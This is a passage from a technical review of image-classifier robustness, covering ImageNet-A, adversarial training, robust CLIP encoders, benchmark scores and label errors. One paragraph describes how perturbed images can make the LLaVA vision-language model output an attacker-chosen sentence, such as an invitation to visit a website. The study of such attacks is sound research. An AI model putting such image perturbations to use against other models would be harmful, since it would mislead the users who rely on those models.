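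Part of the drop in accuracy comes from having more names to choose from, including near-duplicates such as the various towels, so it doesn't necessarily mean the models don't know the objects. But a score of 88% on "ObjectNet" overstates how well a model can name the objects in the full collection.

### Recognising a turned object and judging how far it has turned

A person who recognises an upside-down kettle can also tell that it is upside down, but a model may be able to do one without the other. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests only whether models can judge orientation. It has 2,109 questions about 73 products photographed on a turntable at 5-degree intervals. In the main tasks, a vision-language model gets two views of the same product and has to work out how far the product has turned. The model never has to name the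 product, which always stays upright.

| Task | Average of 12 models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned at all? | 87.8% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| By less than, exactly or more than 90 degrees? | 37.9% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| By a small, medium or large angle? | 40.5% | 42.0% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| By which of nine angles? | 21.7% | 27.2% | 34.6% | 56.5% |

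Guessing would score 33.3% on the second and third tasks and 11.1% on the last. The models detect rotation well but are barely better than chance at estimating how large it is.

On the last task, three open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8% of cases, even though the correct answer was often 30 or 135. Their answers were much the same when the researchers removed the pictures, so the preference for these angles seems to come from the text side of the models. For a turn of 30 degrees, the models mostly answered 90, so they weren't rounding to the nearest of the three angles, which would be 0.

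GPT-4o was tested in both studies and did better at naming turned objects than at judging angles. It picked the right name for 84.8% of the turned objects in the 2024 experiment, where guessing scores 50%, but scored only 42.0% when classifying angles as small, medium or large, where guessing scores 33.3%. The studies used different objects and rotations, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a low score on OR-Bench is not evidence that a model would fail to recognise a chair lying on its side.

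The models' features contain more information about the angle than their answers reflect. When Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal features of three open models, the probes judged whether a turn was small, medium or large more accurately than the models did. Feeding coarse estimates from a small decoder back to each model as text raised its average score on OR-Bench's eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points. But the probes also became much less accurate when they had to pick the exact angle, so at that level of detail the models seem to lack much of the information as well as failing to use what they have.

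## Natural hard examples compared with small-perturbation attacks

Most research on adversarial examples concerns photographs that an attacker has altered slightly, whereas the photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered. Training a model to resist small alterations has mostly failed to help it classify hard, unaltered photographs, and has often made it worse at this.

### Norm-bounded perturbations

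A digital colour picture stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Classifiers usually work with these numbers divided by 255, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a vector $x$ of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is a vector of the same length that the attacker adds to the picture. A common measure of its size is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any one number. The attacker tries to solve

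$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct class and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Every number in the altered picture must also stay between 0 and 1.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes $\varepsilon = 4/255$ as the standard limit for ImageNet. This limit lets each of the image's 150,528 numbers change by at most 4 on the original scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) could become (204, 116, 43).

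The $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary length of the vector $\delta$, allows different changes. A limit of 3 would let every number change by about 2/255 at once, or let nine numbers go from 0 to 1 while the rest stay the same.

To see how such small changes can matter, suppose a class's score were just a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker could raise each number that has a positive weight by 4/255 and lower each of the others by the same amount. The effects would add up, raising the score by $150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 4/255$, or about 23.6. If the attacker chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.06.

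Real networks may behave roughly like weighted sums close to any given picture. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list this local linearity among several proposed explanations of adversarial examples.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{I}\big[\hat{f}(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

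Researchers can't test every possible change to an image, so they estimate robust accuracy by running several strong search algorithms and counting the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound, since a better algorithm might succeed. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and limited the changes to 8/255. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of the unaltered pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

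### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For each batch of training pictures, the algorithm first searches for perturbations that raise the loss, pulling them back inside the limit after every step. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. With ten search steps, as Schlarmann and colleagues used, the model processes each batch about eleven times instead of once.

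The attacks used in training are weaker than those in the final test. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustness in Both Domains* that the strongest attacks take too long to use in training, and that models trained against faster, weaker attacks still withstand stronger ones.

### Searching instead of altering

ImageNet-A came from a search through existing photographs. If $P$ is the pool of downloads with their labels and $A$ is the filter model, the search keeps the set

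$$H = \{(x,y)\in P : A \text{ misclassifies } x \text{ and } p_y^A(x) \le 0.15\}$$

where $p_y^A(x)$ is the probability that $A$ gives the correct class. Hendrycks and colleagues added the 15% limit so that the errors would resemble those from an attack that only tries to push the model away from the right answer. The formula contains no $\delta$ and no $\varepsilon$, because the photographs have no original to stay close to. A photograph can differ from the training pictures in lighting, distance, pose and setting all at once, but the search can only find scenes that somebody has photographed.

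This also changes how researchers know the correct label. An altered photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat", provided the limit on changes is tight enough that people would still call it a cat. A natural example has no original, so a person has to look at every picture, as the graduate students did for ImageNet-A. The original label can also become wrong after an attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures fooled people too.

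Transfer between models matters much more for a fixed collection of photographs than for perturbation attacks. An attacker with access to a new model can compute a new perturbation for it, so the old ones don't need to work. ImageNet-A stays the same for every model tested, so it is useful only if its pictures are also hard for models other than ResNet-50.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison in which most perturbed images fooled only models from the same family as the one attacked, whereas their own photographs lowered the accuracy of every family they tested. This difference may be smaller than it seems, because an attack starts from images that models would otherwise classify correctly, while some of the photographs may be hard for any model.

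The two scores also average different things. Robust accuracy uses the worst allowed perturbation of each picture, recomputed for every model. ImageNet-A accuracy involves a worst case only for the networks used to filter the pictures. For any other model, it is ordinary average accuracy on pictures that those networks misclassified.

### Is it adversarial without an attacker?

*Natural Adversarial Examples* quotes a 2017 OpenAI blog post that defines adversarial examples as inputs an attacker has "intentionally designed" to cause a mistake. Someone who photographs a dragonfly for iNaturalist has no such intention. Hendrycks and colleagues call these photographs adversarial because they selected them for their effect on a model.

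Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the usual focus on small perturbations in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They asked what real attackers want and what limits they face, and found few cases in which an attacker would have to make only small changes to a given picture. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and one who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can start from any picture that serves the purpose and alter it visibly.

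They also point out that an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until one causes an error, so a hard photograph becomes an attack when someone has a reason to use it. A model that gains robustness to small changes but makes more errors on ordinary inputs is easier to defeat this way.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) turned this broader view into a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders build a model that distinguishes birds from bicycles, and attackers may submit any picture that people agree clearly shows one or the other. The model may decline to answer on some pictures, but a single confident mistake counts as a defeat. An unaltered photograph of a bird in an odd pose would be a valid entry, so natural adversarial examples are a special case of unrestricted ones. But the contest allows no confident mistakes, which is a far stricter standard than an accuracy score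 on ImageNet-A.

Some test pictures fall between natural hard examples and small-perturbation attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) groups three sets under "natural adversarial scenarios". The first is ImageNet-A. The second contains pictures with misleading words on them, some on physical labels and others added by software. For the third, an algorithm searched for descriptions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", and an image generator turned them into pictures that classifiers got wrong. These generated pictures have no original image and no limit on perturbation size, but they are not photographs either. Only ImageNet-A fits this literature's original definition of unaltered real images.

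### Adversarial training on natural test sets

If hard photographs and small perturbations exposed the same weakness, adversarial training should help with both. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from a 2020 paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter on several natural test sets. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues give the training limit as 4/255. One of their test sets consists of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. These are the error rates:

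| Test set | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 23.9% | 46.2% |
| ImageNet, the 200 classes of ImageNet-R | 7.9% | 25.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| Blurry photographs | 58.7% | 71.6% |

The adversarially trained network does worse in every row. The ImageNet-A row is the weakest evidence because almost any network weaker than ResNet-50 scores close to zero there. Accuracy fell only from 2.17% to 1.68%, which shows that adversarial training didn't help but not how much it hurt.

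The gap between error rates on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because the error rate rose more on ordinary photographs (17.2 points) than on renditions (4.7 points). A classifier guessing at random among the 200 classes would have an error rate of 99.5% on both sets and a gap of zero.

Dividing each network's accuracy on renditions by its accuracy on photographs gives a slightly fairer comparison. The ratio is 39% for the ordinary network and 42% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training may therefore have made the network slightly less sensitive to the change of medium, but the ordinary network would still be the better choice for classifying drawings.

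ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs. Its scores are error rates relative to AlexNet's, so 100 means the same error rate as AlexNet. Adversarial training worsened the average score from 76.7 to 94.0. It helped with only two kinds of corruption, pixelation and a blur like that of frosted glass. Both destroy fine detail, which suggests that the network learned to rely on it less. With fog, brightness and contrast changes, the network did worse than AlexNet, and its score for fog rose from 66 to 118.

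The network may have learned to disregard fine patterns, which small perturbations can easily disrupt. Salvatore and colleagues mention a related proposal, that networks rely on features that predict the class but are easy to disturb. Giving up those features lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. It doesn't protect against fog, which changes pixels by far more than 4/255, and it can't be expected to help a network find a small lynx on a wooden bridge.

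Robustness to visible changes can be just as narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks were then robust to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns with new colour schemes.

All the results in the table appear to come from a single, weak adversarially trained network that misclassifies almost half of ordinary ImageNet. More recent evidence comes from models that were much stronger to begin with.

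### Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

Two methods fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet to make it resistant to small perturbations. The earlier one, TeCoA, applies ordinary adversarial training to the zero-shot classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this distorts how the encoder handles everything outside those classes, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that TeCoA generalises poorly to other classification tasks.

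Schlarmann and colleagues therefore proposed FARE, which uses no labels. It trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give every perturbed picture nearly the same features as the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$ gives the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Jia and colleagues tested 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA versions of CLIP. These robust versions did about as well as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet but worse on ImageNet-A, where their accuracy was 34.17%. They scored only 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached.

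The size of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-A is uncertain. CLIP ViT-L/14, the version that Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned, scored 71.28% in the zoom experiments by Taesiri and colleagues, which would make the drop very large. But the two studies may have used different class names and different versions of CLIP. A fair test would compare each robust encoder with the encoder it came from, using the same pictures and class names.

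Jia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning against synthetic perturbations doesn't generalise to natural variation. With TeCoA, fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs may well make CLIP forget part of what it learned from the web, even without perturbations. This can't happen with FARE, because at $\varepsilon = 0$ the original encoder already has a training loss of zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. Any drop in a FARE model's performance on natural images must therefore come from the requirement that its features stay stable under perturbation.

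Yet the same kind of training brings CLIP closer to people in another respect. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used NIGHTS, a synthetic dataset where people judged which of two images looked more like a third. The judgements depend on factors such as pose, colour, shape and the number of objects. Random guessing would match people's choices half the time.

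| Version of CLIP ViT-L/14 | Agreement with people, unaltered pictures | Agreement under attack, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.2% | 65.4% |
| TeCoA | 89.1% | 74.9% |

Both robust versions beat the standard one even without an attack. Croce and colleagues saw the same improvement in other CLIP encoders and in DINO, an encoder trained without captions. So adversarial training doesn't make features worse in general. It seems to give more weight to the broad visual properties that people use when they compare pictures, which helps little in naming an object that is small, half hidden or in an unusual place.

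### AdvProp: training on perturbed pictures without aiming for robustness

AdvProp, introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), complicates this account because it trains classifiers on perturbed images and improves their accuracy on ImageNet-A. In tests by Li and colleagues, it raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 6.6 points on ImageNet-A and by 10.3 points on the same objects cropped by hand, so it helps with more than distracting backgrounds.

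AdvProp differs from ordinary adversarial training in how it normalises features. Many networks contain layers that rescale features using their average and spread over a batch of pictures. Perturbed pictures have different statistics from clean ones, so normalising both together uses values that match neither exactly. AdvProp trains on both kinds of picture, with separate normalisation layers for each and shared weights elsewhere. After training, the network classifies test pictures using only the normalisation layers for clean images.

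The perturbed pictures therefore act as data augmentation. The shared weights learn from them, but the network people end up using doesn't have to withstand an attack. Standard adversarial training uses only the perturbed pictures, and the network becomes less accurate on clean ones.

The filtering also magnifies AdvProp's gain. Suppose, as in the earlier ladder example, that ResNet-50 gets 85% of the unfiltered pool right and that all models find the same pictures hard. Each extra point on the pool would then add 6.7 points on ImageNet-A, so AdvProp's 6.6 points could reflect a general improvement of about one point. AdvProp shows that training on perturbed pictures doesn't always harm recognition of natural ones, but not that a model which resists small perturbations will do better on hard photographs.

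### Strong on photographs, fragile under tiny changes

The reverse expectation, that models which handle hard photographs well will also resist small perturbations, fails more dramatically. CLIP ViT-L/14 is far better on ImageNet-A than anything trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked two vision-language models that use it as their image encoder, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, with the standard encoder and with two robust ones trained at 4/255:

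| Image encoder | No attack | $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | $\varepsilon = 4/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
| TeCoA | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |

OpenFlamingo with the standard encoder dropped from 48.5% to 1.8% and then to 0.0%. An attacker can also make LLaVA respond to a picture of a busy street with a sentence of the attacker's choosing, such as an invitation to visit a website. The robust encoders prevent much of this damage but lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder and left the language model unchanged.

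Training on more data may help, but the best evidence concerns larger and more visible changes. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with six kinds of change that have no size limit, including colour shifts, overlaid patterns, ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-R's renditions. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the change. On average, the rate was 3.16 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data, or only about 13.5 points lower over the whole range of dataset sizes.

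Even that benefit seems to come largely from model size, since larger models usually get more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times more data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times more weights lowered it by 12.53. The exact split is uncertain because the fit used 36 models from a limited number of families. They left gradient-based attacks, the usual way to compute norm-bounded perturbations, for future work, so their trends may not hold for tiny changes.

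Larger models seem to do better on both natural hard examples and small-perturbation attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger networks did better against norm-bounded attacks, and they found the same for ImageNet-A. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a similar result for adversarial robustness on ImageNet.

### How much of image space a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric reason why a model can be accurate on photographs and still be easy to attack. They consider all the inputs, including ones no camera would produce, that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set for "cat", they start from random noise and adjust it until the network gives "cat" more than 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio:

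$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$. Equal variance in $k$ directions and none elsewhere gives exactly $k$. With variances of 10, 10 and 0.1, the ratio is about 2.02, so a direction with very little variance hardly counts.

For photographs of one class, the participation ratio is about 20. For the inputs that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to a class, it is over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between picture and description, although photographs of a cat typically reach only about 0.3 with a phrase like "an image of a cat". The inputs that met this threshold still had a participation ratio above 135,000, and a string of random letters gave about the same figure as "a photo of a bedroom".

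The argument is that a set extending in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture into it. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the set with an ellipsoid in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 pictures. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions and about 50 when it extended in all 3,072.

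That model gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. A perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture has a squared length of at most about 3, so a typical attack couldn't cover a squared distance of 50. The random points are also noise, not photographs. Better support comes from 18 real networks of varying robustness. Those with a lower dimension tended to have higher robust accuracy and a greater distance from pictures to the set. This is a correlation, and training for robustness might reduce the dimension without the lower dimension causing the robustness.

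The comparison with people is also approximate, because Salvatore and colleagues use natural photographs to represent what people accept as a cat. People also accept sketches, plush toys and grainy pictures, so the set of images they accept is larger, although it surely excludes noise.

Nearly all of the excess dimensions come from images that nobody would photograph or draw. Training on more web images can teach a network to recognize cats in many more settings and styles while doing little to stop it from classifying noise as a cat. That would explain how CLIP can do well on ImageNet-A and lose nearly all its accuracy to a perturbation of 2/255. Even the most robust of the 18 networks accepted far too many inputs. Salvatore and colleagues found signs of agreement with human perception only in the few classes whose sets of accepted inputs had shrunk to nearly the dimension of natural photographs.

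## How far web-scale pretraining has closed the gap

CLIP and the models built on it now classify most hard photographs correctly, but tiny perturbations still fool them. Accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen from 2.2% for a plain ResNet-50 to 92.6% for the strongest model of 2025. Most of the gain came from pretraining on hundreds of millions to billions of web images, though larger networks and higher-resolution input images also helped.

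### The scores since 2019

The table gives top-1 accuracy. The ObjectNet results cover only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. "Classifier" refers to a model whose final layer, and usually the rest of the network, was trained on ImageNet-1K labels.

| Model | Pretraining data | Tested as | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
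| ResNet-50 | none | classifier | 76.1% | 2.2% | 36.1% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K | classifier | – | 11.4% | 37.2% | – | – |
| ResNet-101 | none | classifier | 76.2% | 2.7% | 37.7% | 25.2% | 32.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 (2018) | 3.5 billion Instagram pictures with hashtags | classifier | 85.4% | 61.0% | – | – | – |
| EfficientNet-L2 (2020) | 300 million unlabelled pictures | classifier | 88.4% | 83.7% | – | – | – |
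| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | 400 million captioned pictures | zero-shot | 76.2% | 77.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 72.3% |
| CoCa (2022) | 4.8 billion pictures | zero-shot | 86.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 77.6% | 82.7% |
| PE-core G (2025) | 5.4 billion captioned pictures | zero-shot | 85.4% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| PE-core G (2025) | the same | linear probe | 89.3% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3-7B (2025) | 1.7 billion pictures without captions | linear probe | 88.4% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% |
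| Xray-Visual (2026) | billions of social-media pictures and videos | linear probe | 89.3% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 72.9% | 83.8% |

More labelled photographs of the same kind helped little, as the two ResNet-50 rows show. The first big jump came from pictures with much less reliable labels. Facebook researchers trained a very large ResNeXt-101 to predict the hashtags on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K. It scored 61.0% on ImageNet-A, the record that a Google team beat in 2020 with a method called Noisy Student. In this method, a network trained on ImageNet predicts labels for 300 million more pictures, and a network at least as large then trains on both sets with noise added. The resulting EfficientNet-L2 reached 83.7% without using captions. Both networks are far bigger than a ResNet-50, so the gains can't all be due to the extra data.

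OpenAI's 2021 CLIP paper compares the largest CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures (76.2%). CLIP is more accurate on the harder test sets, by 74 percentage points on ImageNet-A, 51 on ImageNet-R, 40 on ObjectNet and 35 on ImageNet-Sketch.

Since 2022 the best scores have improved much less. CoCa, a Google model from that year, scored 96.5% on ImageNet-R, the same as PE-core G three years later, and it is still about a point ahead on sketches. PE-core G is ahead by 2.4 points on ImageNet-A and 5.5 on ObjectNet. Developers without a private image collection can now build such a model. CoCa's training data included Google's private image collection, which *Perception Encoder* describes as likely tuned for ImageNet, while PE-core G was trained on publicly available images and their captions.

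The 2026 results are modest. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a Meta encoder that, with a linear probe, beats PE-core G by 3.6 points on ObjectNet, 2.2 on ImageNet-R and 1.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, and ties with it on ImageNet-A. The main evaluations of some new encoders omit these datasets. *TIPSv2* (2026), for example, lists only the standard ImageNet-1K for zero-shot classification.

### The same model, tested two ways

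The table lists PE-core G twice at the same input resolution, once using text descriptions to classify images and once using a linear probe. The probe raises accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 3.9 points but lowers it on all four hard sets, by 3.6 points on ImageNet-A and 8.0 on ObjectNet. A probe trained on ImageNet photographs can learn patterns that don't hold in other images. OpenAI saw the same effect in 2021, when a probe raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but slightly lowered its average accuracy on shifted test sets.

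Zero-shot tests, unlike probes, also give the model a hint about the style of the images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for instance, uses the description "This is an artistic rendering of" followed by the class name for ImageNet-R, and mentions a sketch in the one for ImageNet-Sketch. The hint can't be the main reason for the difference, though, because the largest drop is on ObjectNet, whose pictures are photographs like ImageNet's.

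The choice of test matters most for DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Its 86.9% on ImageNet-A isn't directly comparable with PE-core G's 92.6%, because the first figure comes from a probe and the second from a zero-shot test. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested both models the same way, training a probe on ImageNet, choosing its settings on the ImageNet validation set and applying it unchanged to the other sets. PE-core G then led by only 2.1 points on ImageNet-A, 1.1 on ImageNet-R, 0.6 on sketches and 1.2 on ObjectNet, so a model can evidently come close to it without training on captions.

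Siméoni and colleagues also list ViT-22B, a model trained on labelled images. It beats DINOv3 on ImageNet-R but gets only 74.3% on ObjectNet. Its evaluation used a slightly different protocol, so small differences between its scores and those of the other models mean little.

### Two hundred classes or a thousand

PE-core G scores higher on ImageNet-A (92.6%), whose pictures were chosen to be hard, than on ordinary ImageNet (85.4%). The two scores aren't directly comparable, because ImageNet-A has 200 classes and ordinary ImageNet has 1,000, including many similar dog breeds. A ResNet-50 gets 76.1% over all 1,000 classes and 92.1% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. To know how much of the ImageNet-A gap is left, we would need PE-core G's accuracy on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, which *Perception Encoder* doesn't list among its main results.

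Accuracy can depend heavily on the list of allowed answers. *Xray-Visual Models* reports 88.9% on ImageNet-A with a probe, but only 68.6% for a version of about the same size when ImageNet-A is tested as part of MMEB, a benchmark for general-purpose embedding models. On ImageNet-R, the MMEB score is 95.3%, slightly above the probe's. The ImageNet-A score is probably lower on MMEB because the model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet names, though the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

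ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its score can be compared directly with the ordinary ImageNet score. The gap in accuracy between photographs and sketches was 51.0 points for ResNet-101, 16.0 for CLIP and 8.9 for PE-core G. By this measure, web-scale pretraining has closed about five sixths of the gap. PE-core G's gap is 17.4 points with a linear probe, so the estimate depends heavily on how the model is used.

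### Resolution and model size

Input resolution matters more on some of these sets than on others. The clearest evidence comes from EVA-CLIP-18B, an image-text model with 17.5 billion weights in its image encoder, for which *Perception Encoder* lists scores at two input sizes:

| Input size | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 83.8% | 87.3% | 95.7% | 74.7% | 82.2% |
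| 336 × 336 | 83.9% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 74.3% | 83.6% |

Increasing the input from 224 to 336 pixels helps on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, makes no difference on ordinary photographs and renditions, and slightly hurts on sketches. This fits the differences in object size between the sets. With patches 14 pixels wide, a lynx that takes up a tenth of the picture's width covers about 1.6 patches at 224 pixels and 2.4 at 336, whereas a sketch usually fills the frame already. Resolution probably also explains why Taesiri and colleagues measured 71.28% for CLIP on ImageNet-A, while OpenAI reported 77.1% for the 336-pixel version.

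*Perception Encoder* describes a series of changes to the training recipe, tested on a smaller model with a fixed set of 2.3 billion captioned pictures and roughly constant computing cost. The authors tracked ordinary ImageNet accuracy and an average over six test sets, which includes ordinary ImageNet itself:

- Doubling the batch size, and with it the number of pictures processed, added 0.6 points on ImageNet and 1.1 on the average.
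- A final training stage at 336 pixels added 0.5 and 1.4.
- A different way of encoding patch positions added 0.3 and 0.9.
- Heavier cropping, brightness changes and mirroring added 0.7 to the average, and 2.4 on ObjectNet.

These gains came without adding any images to the dataset, so some of the improvement that seems to come from web-scale data is due to better training methods. These methods barely change the standard ImageNet score.

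Model size has a bigger effect, although in the Perception Encoder family it rises together with resolution:

| Model | Weights in image encoder | Input size | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core B | 0.09 billion | 224 | 78.4% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 71.9% |
| PE-core L | 0.32 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 89.0% | 73.4% | 84.7% |
| PE-core G | 1.88 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 92.6% | 76.5% | 88.2% |

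Going from the B model to the larger L model adds 5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and 27 on ImageNet-A. The smallest model misclassifies more than a third of ImageNet-A, even though it trained on the same 5.4 billion pictures and then learned to imitate the largest model. Models small and fast enough for a phone or camera still fall well short of the headline score.

Small models with similar ImageNet accuracy can also differ widely on ImageNet-A. The versions of SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and PE-core with about 0.1 billion weights and 224-pixel inputs score 76.2%, 78.2% and 78.4% on ordinary ImageNet, and 45.1%, 55.0% and 62.4% on ImageNet-A. This spread isn't very surprising, because adversarial filtering magnifies small differences in ability, but it makes ImageNet-A an unstable measure.

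Larger models don't necessarily do better on natural adversarial examples. Web-DINO and DINOv3 both have 7 billion weights and learned without captions, but Web-DINO learned from uncurated web images. With the same probe, it gets 71.6% on ImageNet-A, against DINOv3's 86.9%. EVA-CLIP-18B has about 55 times as many weights as PE-core L and does no better on ImageNet-A at the same input size.

### When the label is wrong

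A model with a 7% error rate may be right on some of the pictures counted as errors. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, checked this on ordinary ImageNet by reviewing every apparent mistake of one strong model, a vision transformer with 3 billion weights. They used a 20,000-picture subset for which earlier researchers had recorded all the valid labels they could find, not just one. The model scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes.

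Five reviewers went through them and discussed the new cases on which they disagreed. In one, the model had labelled an ordinary-looking yellow car a "taxi cab". The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for its taxis, and concluded that the model was right. They decided that 298 of the 676, or 44%, were correct, unclear or the fault of the original label.

The model scored 97.9% after the review, but about 41% of its 378 real mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, it labelled some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures that several top models get badly wrong into a small test set, ImageNet-M.

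Reviewing only a model's mistakes biases its score upward, because nobody checks the cases where the model agrees with a wrong label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) instead relabelled the whole ImageNet-1K validation set. They found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

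EVA-02, a transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 91.33% on the original labels after Volkov and colleagues set aside the pictures with no valid class. That is above the 88% limit one might expect from a 12% label error. The new annotations reject 4,150 of the original labels on the remaining pictures, and the published accuracies imply that EVA-02 gave the rejected label for at least 1,370 of them, about a third. It presumably learned ImageNet's mistakes from the training set, which has similar ones.

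Models that never trained on ImageNet's labels have no such advantage. An earlier study of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), found that correcting the labels raised GPT-4o's score by 6.0 points and the largest SigLIP 2 model's by 3.0, but left EVA-02's unchanged. GPT-4o had trailed EVA-02 by 13.7 points and now trailed it by 7.7. Zero-shot scores on ordinary ImageNet therefore understate what these models can recognise.

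### How many wrong labels are in the hard sets?

Volkov and colleagues also estimated label errors in the hard sets, without relabelling them. They ran GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP 2 model on each set and kept the pictures on which both gave the same answer. On relabelled ImageNet pictures of the same classes, they knew how often such a shared answer is wrong. If the shared answer contradicts the official label more often than that on a hard set, they blame the label for the excess:

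$$\hat{N}_{\text{err}} = (\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{bench}} - \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{IN1k}}) \times |\mathcal{I}_{\text{bench}}|$$

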